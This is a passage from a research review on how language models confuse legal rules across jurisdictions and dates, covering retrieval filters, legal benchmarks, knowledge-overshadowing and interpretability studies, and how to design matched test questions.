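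Storing every amendment doesn't solve this by itself. An amending law usually gives only the new wording, so someone has to apply the amendments to reconstruct the text as it stood in a given year. If the database's publisher hasn't done so, the model has to.

Provisions from different places can be just as hard to tell apart, because legislatures copy from one another. US states base much of their unemployment insurance law on a single federal statute. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) compares Colorado's definition of an employer with the federal one. Both use nearly identical sentences to cover anyone who employs at least one person for part of a day on twenty days of the year, each in a different week. Google's Gemini nevertheless gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks. Returning the wrong sentence would do no harm here because the rule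 is the same, but the sentences would be almost as similar if Colorado had changed twenty days to ten.

A national search has to find a few relevant statutes among a great many. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) includes 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law in more than 50 US jurisdictions and about 1.8 million statutes to search, of which at most ten are relevant to any one question.

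Similar provisions also exist within one country's laws. In an earlier Thai benchmark, Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that the correct provisions for a set of tax questions came from four laws, but their system retrieved wrong ones from 21. Thailand's Revenue Code and Petroleum Act, for example, both have a section on the authority of tax assessors. People who write to the Revenue Department often leave out details that are implicit in the Revenue Code, which makes the right section harder to find. The researchers suggest searching only the relevant laws when a question clearly belongs to one field.

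With a *filter*, the publisher labels each passage with the place and dates it covers, and the software discards passages with the wrong labels before it searches.

### The Munich benchmark

Prior and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, tested a date filter with 312 questions about six German federal statutes covering civil, tax, building and commercial law, and criminal procedure. A language model wrote 697 questions and answers from pairs of old and new provisions. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer rejected more than half, including those where both versions of the provision led to the same result.

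Of the 312 questions, 115 depend on amendments made after the tested models' training cut-off. In one, a tenant objects by email on February 20, 2025, ten days after receiving notice to leave. The landlord says the objection is invalid because it isn't a letter signed by hand. He would have been right in 2024, when the German Civil Code required a written, signed objection. Since January 1, 2025, the Code has required only "text form", which includes email, so the tenant's objection is valid.

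The other 197 questions concern events governed by an earlier version of the law. For example, a police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol on March 3, 2017 and orders a blood test without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because police could not order such tests themselves until a new rule allowed it in August 2017. A model that applies current law therefore gets the answer wrong.

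The researchers ran the models in four settings. In the first, the model answered unaided, and in the second it could search the web. The last two used filtered retrieval, in which the model identified the relevant statute and a simple program removed every version not in force on the date given in the question. One of these settings then found the closest passages by embedding, while the other showed the model the statute's table of contents and let it choose which sections to read.

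The table covers the 113 earlier-law questions that depend on a single provision. It gives the percentage of answers that received full marks for the legal outcome and for applying the right version.

| Model and measure | Unaided | Web search | Filter and table of contents | Filter and embeddings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, outcome | 35 | 64 | 81 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, version | 15 | 63 | 68 | 73 |
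| GPT-5.2, outcome | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2, version | 35 | 45 | 48 | 56 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, outcome | 37 | 40 | 44 | 50 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, version | 12 | 15 | 47 | 48 |

Another language model marked the answers. Its marks agreed well with those of a legal expert who scored 192 of them (a correlation of 0.85).

The unaided scores are probably too low. The prompt told models to answer only from the legal texts provided and to refuse if the information was insufficient, but in this setting they received no texts. Claude refused 25 of the 113 questions unaided, but none when it could search the web. It got the outcome right on 45% of the 88 questions it answered unaided, so part of its improvement from 35% to 64% came from answering more questions. Refusals can't explain most of the improvement in choosing the version, because Claude's unaided accuracy there is still only 19% when refusals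 are excluded.

Web search helped GPT-5.2 find the right version more often but did not improve its outcomes. The outcome is often a yes or no, which a model can get right for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 reached the correct outcome unaided in half of its answers, but its reasoning earned full marks in only 12%.

Models with web search also did worse on older events, scoring 0.20 to 0.24 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 for events before late October 2014 than for later ones. The other settings showed no significant difference. Prior and colleagues think search engines favor fresh content. Old versions of statutes may also be harder to find, since Germany has no official, machine-readable database of them. The researchers had to use a privately run website.

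Filtered retrieval gave the best outcomes for all three models, but the filter may not be the only reason, because models in those settings also got a clean collection of statutes instead of web search results. Prior and colleagues turned the filter off for some of the questions and report a substantial drop in accuracy, but they give no figures.

Claude also made errors about versions, even though the filter had already removed text from the wrong date. It got full marks for the version in only 68% to 73% of its answers. In some of the others, it may have read the wrong section or relied on what it learned in training.

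The gains were larger for amendments made after the training cut-off. GPT-5.1's correct outcomes rose from 40% unaided to 47% with web search and 83% with filtered retrieval. Claude Sonnet 3.7's rose from 24% unaided to 63% with web search and at least 83% with filtered retrieval. Retrieval works well for this kind of outdated knowledge because the model only needs the new text.

### When the date has to be worked out

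Each question in the Munich benchmark states a date that leads the filter to the right version of the law, but real disputes often involve several dates. Suppose the landlord had given notice on December 20, 2024 and the tenant had emailed her objection on January 5, 2025. Unless a transitional rule said otherwise, the date of her objection would determine which rule applied, and the email would be valid. A filter that used the first date would retrieve only the old rule, so the model would have a genuine source for the wrong answer and no sign that a newer version existed.

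Filtering sources by the date of the events can exclude law that applies to them. The prisoner in *DiFraia* sued in 2023, and a filter set to that year would have removed *Berk*, the 2026 ruling that revived his claim. The Chinese cases in *TALD-Bench* raise the same problem, since the Civil Code governs some events that happened before it took effect. De Martim recommends that databases record separately when a provision was in force and which events it applies to. That would help, but the model would still have to identify which event matters.

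Of the abilities that Li and colleagues tested, a filter mainly replaces one, knowing when each version of a statute was in force.

In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to put dates in its own searches. Their system, LegalSearch-R1, uses a small model that can search the web, open pages and look up 16 Chinese statutes in all their past versions. When the small model queries the statute collection, a second model extracts any dates from the query and the software filters out versions from other periods.

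The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning. It attempted each question eight times, and training made the more successful attempts more likely. It was rewarded only for a correct final answer in the required format, not for including dates, but it still learned to include them much more often. In tests it made 502 searches that specified a time, while other search agents built on the same underlying model made 97 to 227.

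Access to legal sources had a very large benefit when the task was to give the exact text of an article at a given date, such as Article 46 of the Criminal Procedure Law in March 2004. LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.7 out of 100 for matching the text, compared with 63.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model working from memory. The benefit was hard to see on multiple-choice case analysis, where LegalSearch-R1 scored 46.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 50.0.

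The first result mostly shows that copying a statute is easier than remembering it. Case analysis is closer to what a lawyer does, but only 16 of its 128 test questions mention a year, so it is a weak test of whether the system chooses the right date. LegalSearch-R1 improved on its starting model, which scored 31.3, but that improvement could have come from practice on similar questions as much as from better searches.

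One example does require the model to choose between laws. A couple made a handwritten will in 2001, a notarized will in 2002 and an audio-recorded will in 2004, the year they both died. Under the Inheritance Law of the time, a recording could not override a notarized will. Under the Civil Code, in force since 2021, the latest will prevails. LegalSearch-R1 correctly chose the notarized will.

In the transcript that Fan and colleagues print, the search returned two articles of the Code along with the old Inheritance Law, although the queries specified 2004. The model had already noted that the events took place between 2001 and 2004 and that it needed the law of that time, so it disregarded the newer articles. Fan and colleagues credit the filter, which they say returned the old law and not the Code, but the example is better evidence that a model can choose between two versions it has read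 than that the filter works.

### Surveys of all fifty states

Lawyers and officials often need to know which states have a particular rule. LaborBench tests whether models can answer such questions about unemployment insurance. Its answer key is a comparison of state laws that the US Department of Labor publishes. In their original test of the benchmark, Hariri and Ho found that retrieval raised models' F1 scores by 0.18.

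*F1* combines *precision* (P), the share of a tool's yes answers that are correct, and *recall* (R), the share of the true yes answers that the tool finds.

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Lexis+ AI was right 69% of the time when it said a state had a law (precision), but it found only 29% of the laws (recall), so its F1 was 0.41 (2 × 0.69 × 0.29 ÷ 0.98).

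In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench to test two commercial survey tools and STARA, a research system that some of them had helped build. STARA keeps each provision together with its definitions, cross-references and parent sections, then has a language model decide whether the provision answers the question.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
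| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STARA | 76 | 87 | 81 |
| Westlaw AI | 50 | 91 | 64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 69 | 29 | 41 |
| Best system from the original test | 57 | 81 | 67 |
| Always answering yes | 50 | 100 | 67 |

Afane and colleagues report an F1 of 73% for always answering yes in their text but 67% in their table, and the formula yields 67%. Even that may be too high, because their counts of wrong answers suggest that the correct answer was yes for only about two in five questions. That would put the baseline nearer 60%, slightly below Westlaw AI. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Westlaw AI because it accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from many questions.

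These scores don't measure conflation. The researchers checked all 181 cases where STARA's answer was yes and the official survey's was no. STARA was right in 135 of them, because the survey had missed the law. Correcting for this raised STARA's F1 to 91%. Of the 46 real errors, 44 misinterpreted a provision and only two cited the wrong state's law.

Wrong-state errors were probably rare because STARA works through one state's code at a time, which has much the same effect as filtering by state. Date errors were more common, though Afane and colleagues say only that "many" of the 44 came from expired rules that remain in the code. For instance, Michigan's current statute still includes the method for calculating benefits for benefit years that began before October 1, 2000, and STARA reported that method as Michigan's. The question didn't say whether expired rules counted, so some of these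 answers are arguably not errors.

A filter that checks only whether a section is in force would keep the Michigan section, because the section is current even though one of its rules is not. Vermont's code similarly sets one wage test for benefit years that began between January 1988 and March 1993, and a different test for later years in the next paragraph. Software would have to label each paragraph with its own dates to tell the two tests apart.

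Filters can also remove the right law. STARA used keyword filters to reduce the cost of searching, and these sometimes excluded provisions with unusual wording. STARA missed 69 laws, 24 of them on two questions where states phrase the rule very differently.

Nobody has made a similar count for the commercial tools. Many of the paper's examples involve the right state but the wrong subject. For example, Westlaw AI's answer that Alaska could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits cited Alaskan provisions on child support and other debts.

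According to Westlaw AI, Tennessee employers could lower their tax rate by making voluntary payments within 120 days of the start of the year. The Tennessee statute it cited contains no such provision, and Afane and colleagues call the details fabricated. But federal law sets a 120-day limit for states that allow such payments, so the deadline may have come from federal law or from one of those states.

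A wrong number is easier to trace to another state than a wrong yes-or-no answer. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked models for the income limits for Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes. The 153 questions covered three limits in each state and the District of Columbia. On 47 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong number that matched another state's limit on both of two attempts. Some of these numbers also matched the correct state's own limit from an earlier year or under another way of reporting it. Excluding them reduced the count to 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 37 to 10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

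Claude's answer for parents in Oklahoma, for example, was 41% of the federal poverty level. That is Iowa's current limit, but it was also Oklahoma's in 2018, so the answer could be out of date. The models had no access to sources, so the test can't show how many of the errors retrieval would prevent.

### Retrieval and further training in *CrossLex*

When a question covers several places, the software can't limit itself to the law of one. Yang and colleagues tested retrieval on *CrossLex*, the benchmark on which models had much more trouble matching conclusions to China, California and Germany than answering for one place. Their search identified the jurisdiction, then looked only in its laws for passages that shared words with the question.

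This helped models choose the right answer in some settings, but brought limited gains in the score that combines correct conclusions with correct citations. Yang and colleagues conclude that models must also connect each retrieved law to the right conclusion. A matching question requires Chinese, Californian and German law together, so a filter can't determine which law supports which conclusion. The search method may also have limited the gains, because matching words is a fairly crude way to search laws in three languages. A better search might have helped more.

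Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task, produced larger gains. Small models fine-tuned on *CrossLex* questions gave much better citations without losing accuracy, and some approached or beat much larger commercial models on the combined score.

It isn't clear that these models learned a general skill of keeping jurisdictions apart. When Yang and colleagues divided the data, they kept all the questions about one set of facts together, but not the seven sets of facts for each legal issue, so most issues in the test probably also appeared in training with different facts. A model could have learned which Chinese, Californian and German provisions deal with contracts made by minors, then cited them again for a different minor. Testing the models on issues absent from training would show whether they had learned the general skill.

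### What a filter removes and what it leaves

Filtering sources by jurisdiction and date works best when the question states both and the database labels each provision correctly. The filter can then exclude the Pennsylvania deadline from results for a Delaware claimant, or the 2015 Thai amendment from results for a dispute over an earlier death. The model can still recall the wrong version from training, but it has the right text to work from.

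Labels on statutes don't capture changes made by courts. Brazil's constitution has stated the presumption of innocence in the same words since 1988, but De Martim describes how courts changed its meaning. In 1991 they allowed prison sentences to begin after a first appeal failed, in 2009 they required a final judgment, in 2016 they reversed that, and in 2019 they restored the 2009 rule. A date filter on the constitution would return identical text for all four years. The filter would have to cover the rulings too, and the database would have to record which of them later courts had rejected.

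Filtering by the stage of a case is even harder, because a single opinion can state the standards for several stages. Software would need to label each statement by stage, and the stage of the user's case would have to be clear from the question.

Jurisdictions also overlap, so a strict filter by place can discard law that the answer needs. For a malpractice suit in Delaware's federal court, keeping only Delaware law would remove *Berk* and the Federal Rules, while keeping only federal law would remove Delaware's two-year deadline, which still applies there. The search therefore has to return both federal and Delaware law. The Delaware chapter that contains the deadline also contains the affidavit requirement, so the model then has to determine that the federal court applies the deadline but not the affidavit requirement.

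## What the failure shows about scope-tracking

When Allens tested AI systems on Australian law in 2025, one GPT-4o response stated that a foreign patent doctrine is not part of Australian law and then applied it anyway. This was a failure of *scope-tracking*, which means keeping each rule tied to the jurisdiction or context where it holds while reasoning and answering.

It is tempting to explain most conflation in the same way. The argument runs:

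1. The model knows the competing rules.
2. The question gives enough information to identify the scope.
3. The model still answers with a rule from another scope.
4. So the fault lies in connecting the rule to its scope, not in missing knowledge.

The patent answer satisfies all three premises, since the prompt asked for Australian law. So does GPT-4.1's performance in the choice-of-law experiment, where it got every Wyoming case wrong despite having the text of Wyoming's rule. Most other results support one or two of the premises and leave the rest uncertain.

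### Does the model know both rules?

The main evidence for the first premise is that the same models failed old-law cases but did well on the two quizzes by Huang and colleagues. A real case is harder than the quizzes because the model has to produce the provision on its own.

Half of the provisions in the quiz on statutory versions came from the older statutes, so a model that always answered "Civil Code" would have scored 50%. Every model did far better, so the preference for newer law mostly disappeared when the question was about versions. Where the Code had added distinctive content to wording it shared with the older law, the researchers favored the longer Code text, and the extra content may have made the quiz easier by serving as a clue.

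The quiz also covers different provisions from the cases, so a model could do very well on it without knowing the old rule on guarantees that decides a particular dispute.

The response to reminders is better evidence. GLM-4.7 has the same legal knowledge whether its reasoning is switched on or off, but the short reminder about dates helped it much more with reasoning on. Missing knowledge can't explain that difference. But the scoring probably gives credit for naming the right statute even without the exact article, so the improvement doesn't show that GLM-4.7 knew what the old statutes required.

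In other tests, the first premise is false. When Prior and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about German amendments made after its training cut-off, its unaided reasoning never earned full marks. The model had never seen these rules, so it could not have tracked their scope.

### Does the question identify the scope?

The Australian prompts and the questions in *CrossLex* name the place, so the second premise holds for them. In *TALD-Bench*, the model has to infer the scope from the facts of the case.

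Judges can disagree about which event is decisive, as the US Supreme Court justices did in the case of the Greek immigrant who had trouble re-entering the country. If a model's answer agrees with the dissent in such a case, it is a contestable legal judgment and doesn't necessarily show that the model matched a rule to the wrong date.

Some of the Chinese courts may also have cited the wrong version, which would make those reference answers wrong. That could lower a model's score slightly but could not explain the very low scores on old-law cases unless the courts were wrong most of the time.

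### Does the answer come from another scope?

A wrong answer supports the third premise only if it is right somewhere else. The matching questions by Yang and colleagues don't establish that GPT-5.6's wrong answers were right elsewhere, and its failures probably came largely from the test format. Claude Opus 4.8's partial errors are better evidence for the premise.

*TALD-Bench* has at least one similar result. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.72 on new-law cases at its second-highest effort setting but 0.31 at the highest. Its old-law score also fell, from 0.09 to almost zero. A change in which law the model preferred should have raised one score while lowering the other. The drop may come from answers that ran too long or broke the required format, but Huang and colleagues do not discuss it.

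The third premise is fairly well supported for the nine models in the main experiment, because in most of their errors they cited the Civil Code where an older statute governed.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is vague because it fits several different failures. A model might never have connected the rule to its scope, or the connection might exist but be overridden by a more common one. The model might also be able to check the scope but not do so. Developers would need a different remedy for each failure.

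### Four explanations and what they predict

The table compares four possible causes of conflation. The predictions assume that each cause acts alone, which is probably rare.

| Explanation | Effect of a reminder | Effect of supplying the governing text | Rare jurisdictions | Direction of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model never learned the rarer rule | Little | Large | More errors | Mixed, with many answers wrong everywhere |
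| Frequent examples crowd out rarer ones | Some | Partial, since the common rule may still win | More errors, even where the model can state the local rule | From rare to common |
| The model does not check scope | Large, if it knows the rules | Large, if no competing text is present | More errors only where the default does not apply | Toward the default |
| The model makes a reasonable guess | None, unless the question contains the answer | None, unless the text settles the scope | More errors for users the guess leaves out | Toward the likeliest user |

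Ignorance could explain the results of the study of Los Angeles, London and Sydney, where models made the most errors about Sydney and often misdescribed real provisions. Research outside law makes this explanation plausible. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models retain rarely mentioned facts less reliably, and *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that factual recall depends on both model size and topic frequency. If ignorance is the cause, supplying the legal text should also help a great deal, as it did on the German amendments.

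In Wang and Suresh's audit, models asked in English about taxes or pensions often assumed the US, which is consistent with reasonable guessing. Such guessing cannot explain an answer that uses another country's law after the prompt has named Australia.

A failure to check scope fits the Chinese results best. The models mostly erred by applying current law to cases governed by old law, and reminders helped those that could reason before answering. But Claude Opus 4.6 still scored no higher than about 0.15 on old-law cases with the longer reminder, so prompting a model to check is not always enough.

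Some of what looks like checking which law applies may also be a change in which law the model cites by default. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.03 on old-law cases and 0.80 on new-law cases at its lowest setting, and 0.36 and 0.61 at its second-highest. It gained more on old-law cases than it lost on new-law cases, so it probably did get better at telling them apart, but part of the gain came from citing old law more often.

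The explanations can also work together. Frequent examples may give a model its default, and the default then causes an error because the model doesn't check it.

### When common examples mask rarer ones

*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines how frequent examples can cause errors even if every statement in the training data is true. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo 7B, a small open model, gave a list that included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The answer met the condition "AI scientist" but not "female". Similarly, a question about the malpractice deadline in Delaware might produce the deadline that appears most often with "malpractice" in the training data.

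The researchers call this *knowledge overshadowing*. It differs from ignorance because the model may have learned the rarer fact well enough to give it in other circumstances. Their follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), measures the effect with a ratio:

R = p(common answer | rare question) ÷ p(common answer | common question)

Suppose a model gives Pennsylvania's sixty days in answer to 90% of questions about Pennsylvania and 45% of questions about Delaware. R is then 0.45 ÷ 0.90, or 0.5.

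To control what the models had seen, the researchers trained them on artificial sequences of words. R rose with the imbalance between common and rare examples:

R(P) = α log(P ÷ P₀)

Here P is the number of common examples for each rare one, and α and P₀ are constants that the researchers estimated from the results. Each tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to R. The formula, together with similar ones for length and model size, predicted the error rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8%.

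The 2024 paper reports large effects in ordinary language too. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on invented events and asked where each had happened. R was 51% when common examples outnumbered rare ones by 10 to 1, and 74% at 100 to 1. For questions about when events happened, R rose from 46% to 71% across the same ratios.

These tests differ from conflation across place and time because the model had to supply the place or date as its answer. In a legal question, the user states the place and the model has to find the rule that applies there.

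R also rose when the shared wording was long compared with the words that distinguished the rare case. In one example about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o put the chance that the cat was alive at zero when the question was short and at 50% when the question described the contents of the box at length. A long account of a medical injury that mentions Delaware once has the same structure, so the theory predicts more conflation for it than for a one-line question. The published results for *CrossLex* and *TALD-Bench* don't break scores down by length.

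Two other predictions fit the Chinese results poorly. Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models, but among the three Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, the largest did best on old-law cases. Asking Llama 2 to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on overshadowed questions about time from 41.4% to 40.4%, whereas the reminders in the Chinese tests worked mainly in models that reasoned. The comparison is weak because the systematic overshadowing tests covered only older models with at most 13 billion parameters, and GPT-4o and other large models appear only in single examples.

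The direction of the errors is also a problem, since chatbots seemed to favor older law in the small Indian test and newer law in the Chinese one. Overshadowing could explain both if the training data contained more old law than new for India and more new law than old for China, but nobody has counted the legal texts.

### How models connect facts to dates

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) looked inside four open models to find where the connection between a fact and its date comes from. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and included versions of Llama and Qwen. The researchers used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer is Real Madrid. Changing the year to 2020 makes the right answer Juventus.

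A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer information can pass from earlier words to later ones. The researchers blocked information about the year from reaching particular words and measured how much less likely the right answer became. They found that the year affects the answer by two routes. In the early and middle layers, it changes how the model represents the name, so that "Cristiano Ronaldo" comes to mean the player as he was in that year. In later layers, information about the year passes directly to the last word of the prompt. For most questions, the model used both routes.

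They also copied the model's internal representation of the name from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, which moved the prediction toward the first year's answer. A general signal for the year, calculated from other people's names, produced at most about a quarter of that effect. The models therefore seem to learn much of the connection separately for each subject. If legal rules work the same way, a model might handle dates well for a famous statute and badly for an obscure one.

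The study can't explain why models fail, because Niwa and colleagues kept only questions the models answered correctly. They also didn't test places.

In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused errors in three models by switching off one or two small components in each that seemed to handle dates. Phi-3-mini's score on dated facts fell from 35.4% to 26.0%, and Llama 2's fell from 29.7% to 25.6%. Scores on facts that don't change over time were almost unaffected. When Llama 2 had to name South Korea's president in a given year, it chose the president from another year more often than before.

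Damaging a specific part of the model caused this error without removing the facts. The error is like applying a statute from the wrong date, but ordinary legal errors may not have the same cause. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, traced still smaller components in three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They found that date information spreads across layers in parallel, so there may be no single part to repair.

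### How models keep track of pairs in a prompt

Separate research examines how models keep track of facts given in the prompt, such as which of several people goes with which country. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that models attach matching internal tags to both items in a pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that models also use a pair's position in the prompt, which becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list, along with two other mechanisms that give sharper signals. It tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

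Larger models can still lose track of entities. *Slot Machines* (2026) tested sentences that require a model to store information about two entities on the same word. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B regularly answered incorrectly, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were correct most consistently.

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested whether a model still contains the correct pairing when it answers wrongly. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight actions and included 64 random tokens as a distraction. The model had to give the action paired with one of the nouns. They then trained a *probe*, a simple program, to predict the correct action from the model's internal numbers.

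On questions the models got wrong, the probe beat a 12.5% guessing rate by about 20 percentage points on average. Pushing the model's internal state toward the probe's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 points in the eight models the researchers tested this way. So in this task, some wrong answers came from information the model contained but didn't use, as the argument about scope-tracking requires.

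The result largely disappeared when a pairing applied only within a stated part of the prompt, which is the version most like a legal rule. On those failures, the probe did little better than guessing. It also did poorly when a later instruction replaced an earlier pairing, and stating the replacement rule in the prompt did not help. The paper reports these results for one small model, Pythia-1.4B, in which there was little sign that the correct limited pairing was present for the probe to recover.

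None of these studies of masking, dates or pairings tested legal rules. They make it more plausible that a model can hold a fact and lose the condition attached to it, but they don't identify the cause of any legal error.

### Two findings on newer-law bias

Huang and colleagues found a strong preference for newer law, while Prior and colleagues call their own evidence of recency bias "mixed". The results are compatible because the tests measured different things.

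The Chinese test compares scores on cases under current law with scores on cases under earlier law, so a preference for current law appears as a gap between them. In the German test of recency bias, earlier law governs every question, and Prior and colleagues only compared older events with more recent ones. A model that always applied the current statute would fail on both groups of questions, so the comparison would show no gap.

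The researchers define recency bias as preferring a newer text when the older one is available. Only web search gave models much chance to do that, because it could return both versions. It was also the only setting with a significant gap, which they attribute to search engines rather than the models.

The old and current versions of the text lead to different results on every question, so a model that knew the current text and always applied it would get nearly every outcome wrong. In their results, the three unaided models got between 45% and 50% of outcomes right on the single-provision questions they didn't refuse to answer.

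This looks more like guessing than a strong preference for current law. The models' reasoning earned full marks on at most 12% of the questions, so they may not have learned either version well. Chinese statutes are also easier to tell apart by name, because the Civil Code replaced laws with other titles. The German Civil Code kept its name through every amendment, so a model could apply the wrong version without its citations showing any preference.

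### Lawyers confuse scopes too

Federal judges did worse than most of the models in the choice-of-law experiment, and police officers in India kept thinking in the old section numbers after the new code took effect. One could argue that conflation is an ordinary legal mistake and reveals nothing particular about AI.

The reply is right that perfection is an unfair standard, but the human errors don't weaken the argument about scope-tracking. A judge who knows both states' rules and applies the wrong one has also failed to connect a rule to its scope, so the problem isn't unique to machines.

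Lawyers also have context that a chatbot usually lacks. A Delaware malpractice lawyer mostly handles Delaware cases, and her files identify the court and the stage of the case. A chatbot may answer a Delaware patient and a German tenant within the same minute, with only their messages to work from.

Human and model errors can also follow different patterns. Most judges who had a Wyoming case chose the expected law, while GPT-4.1 never did. A client can get a second opinion from a lawyer who doesn't share the first one's mistake, but asking GPT-4.1 again would not have helped.

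### Instructions that apply to part of a task

People often give AI systems rules with limits. A user might tell an agent to use British spelling in a letter but not in the passages it quotes, or to leave a folder alone until certain tests pass. If models apply legal rules outside their limits, they might do the same with these instructions.

The legal evidence supports that only weakly, because most of it concerns rules that models recalled from training, whereas an instruction is already in the prompt. The closest legal comparison is the choice-of-law experiment, which gave the models every source. The best models made no errors in it, but each case was a single question, and an agent may have to keep track of a limit through hours of work.

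*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure in agents, which chose the right tool but used it on the wrong person or file, for example by emailing the wrong Alex. No model in the overall results chose the wrong tool. The parallel is only partial because some of the requests were ambiguous, and because identifying the right target is different from recognizing when a rule applies.

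Even within law, evidence about dates may not carry over to places. Huang and colleagues leave open whether models have similar defaults about jurisdiction. The most direct evidence on instructions that apply to only part of a prompt is the *Legible Failures* experiment with Pythia-1.4B. This experiment is a reason to test current agents on such instructions, but it gives no estimate of how often they would fail.

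## How to test for conflation

You can test for conflation by asking a model the same question about several places, dates or courts and checking whether its answer changes when the law does. Published benchmarks do this for places or for dates. With help from a lawyer in each place, a reader could build a small test that covers both, as well as the court and the stage of the case.

### Writing matched questions

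Suppose a patient injured by her surgeon asks when she must file an expert's statement. Delaware's state courts require it with the complaint, Delaware's federal court no longer requires it, and Pennsylvania's state courts allow sixty days after she sues. A *matched question set* would consist of three versions of her question with the same facts, each naming a different one of these courts.

All three versions can share four answer options: the three rules above and a *decoy*, a rule that applies in none of the three courts. A model that ignores the court will give the same answer each time and get at most one version right. The share of sets in which a model answers all three versions correctly is therefore a useful score by itself.

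A template makes the versions easy to produce. Curran and colleagues used one with slots for the scenario and the place, and named a city instead of a country because local rules decide some questions. A fuller template would add slots for the date of the events, the court and the stage of the case. Dated questions should include events governed by the old law and events governed by the new. To vary the stage, testers could have a worker suing for discrimination ask whether she needs evidence yet, once when she files her complaint and once when her employer seeks summary judgment.

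A test for conflation also needs questions whose answers stay the same when the scope changes. Moving the patient's suit from Delaware's state court to its federal court changes the answer about the expert's statement, but she normally has two years to sue in either court. Without questions like the one about the deadline, a model that changes its answer whenever the court changes would appear to distinguish the courts correctly. *INCLUDE-2.0* uses questions with the same answer everywhere as a control for language ability. It excludes questions whose answers vary by region from its measure of missing regional knowledge, because a model may get one wrong by answering for the wrong jurisdiction.

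It also helps to change one condition at a time. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend pairing each prompt with a near miss. For example, their Veterans Affairs question is paired with one in which the opponent is a private company and "thirty days" is correct. If two conditions change together, a tester can't tell from a wrong answer which one the model missed.

Every version of the question needs its own checked answer. Two lawyers should answer it independently, without seeing any model's response, and record the provision they relied on and the date they checked it.

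### Ways of giving the scope

Users rarely supply the court and date as neatly as a test question does. The same matched set can therefore appear in six conditions.

| Condition | What the model sees | Good response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated | She is suing in Delaware state court | Delaware's rule |
| Inferable | Her papers come from the Superior Court in New Castle County | Delaware's rule |
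| Omitted | No place or court | A question or a stated assumption |
| Mentioned early | Delaware state court in the first message, the question twenty messages later | Delaware's rule |
| Changed midway | She first plans to sue in Delaware, then files in Pennsylvania state court | Pennsylvania's rule |
| Contradicted | She is suing in Delaware state court, but the search returns Pennsylvania's rule | Delaware's rule |

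A clue meant to imply the jurisdiction has to point to only one place. "Wilmington" wouldn't work, because both North Carolina and Delaware have a Wilmington.

When the scope appears early in a conversation, a model can lose it in more than one way. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compares answers to the final message alone, to that message with a compressed history, and to the full conversation. In a legal test, if a model answers correctly with the full conversation but incorrectly with the compressed history, the summary probably left out the relevant state.

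The tester must also decide whether each model writes its own earlier replies or is given a fixed history. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compared the two. On tasks where the user kept revising details, models usually did better with a fixed history, because their own summaries could preserve outdated values. A fixed history gives every model the same test, but it would hide a model's tendency to write "since you're in Delaware" after the user has moved the case.

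The best template for testing scopes that change midway comes from outside law. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) updated facts during conversations and in activity logs. They recorded whether each wrong answer was an old value of the right fact, a value of some other fact, or neither. In a simple test of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, 331 of 333 wrong answers were old values. They also used two controls that a legal test should copy: an equally long text with no updates, which separates the effect of change from that of length, and a *snapshot* that gives only the current facts.

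The snapshots made a large difference on the hardest task, which used logs of 2,048 operations. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly from the full log and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Claude's responses hit the length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly from the snapshots. Tracking a client who moves her case once is much easier, so these scores are little evidence of how often current models would miss the move.

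Tests should also vary how clearly the user announces a change. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and Ostuni, 2026) found that open-weight models often carried over context from an earlier topic even when the user clearly signaled a new one. Other changes should come up only in passing. In a worked example from *PersEvalBench* (2026), a user insists that a course must be fully online because of unpredictable working hours, and later mentions that the hours have become regular. In a legal version, a patient says she is "definitely" suing in Delaware and later remarks that her lawyer filed in Philadelphia. Some conversations should name another state without changing which state's law applies, as when the patient mentions her sister's case in Ohio.

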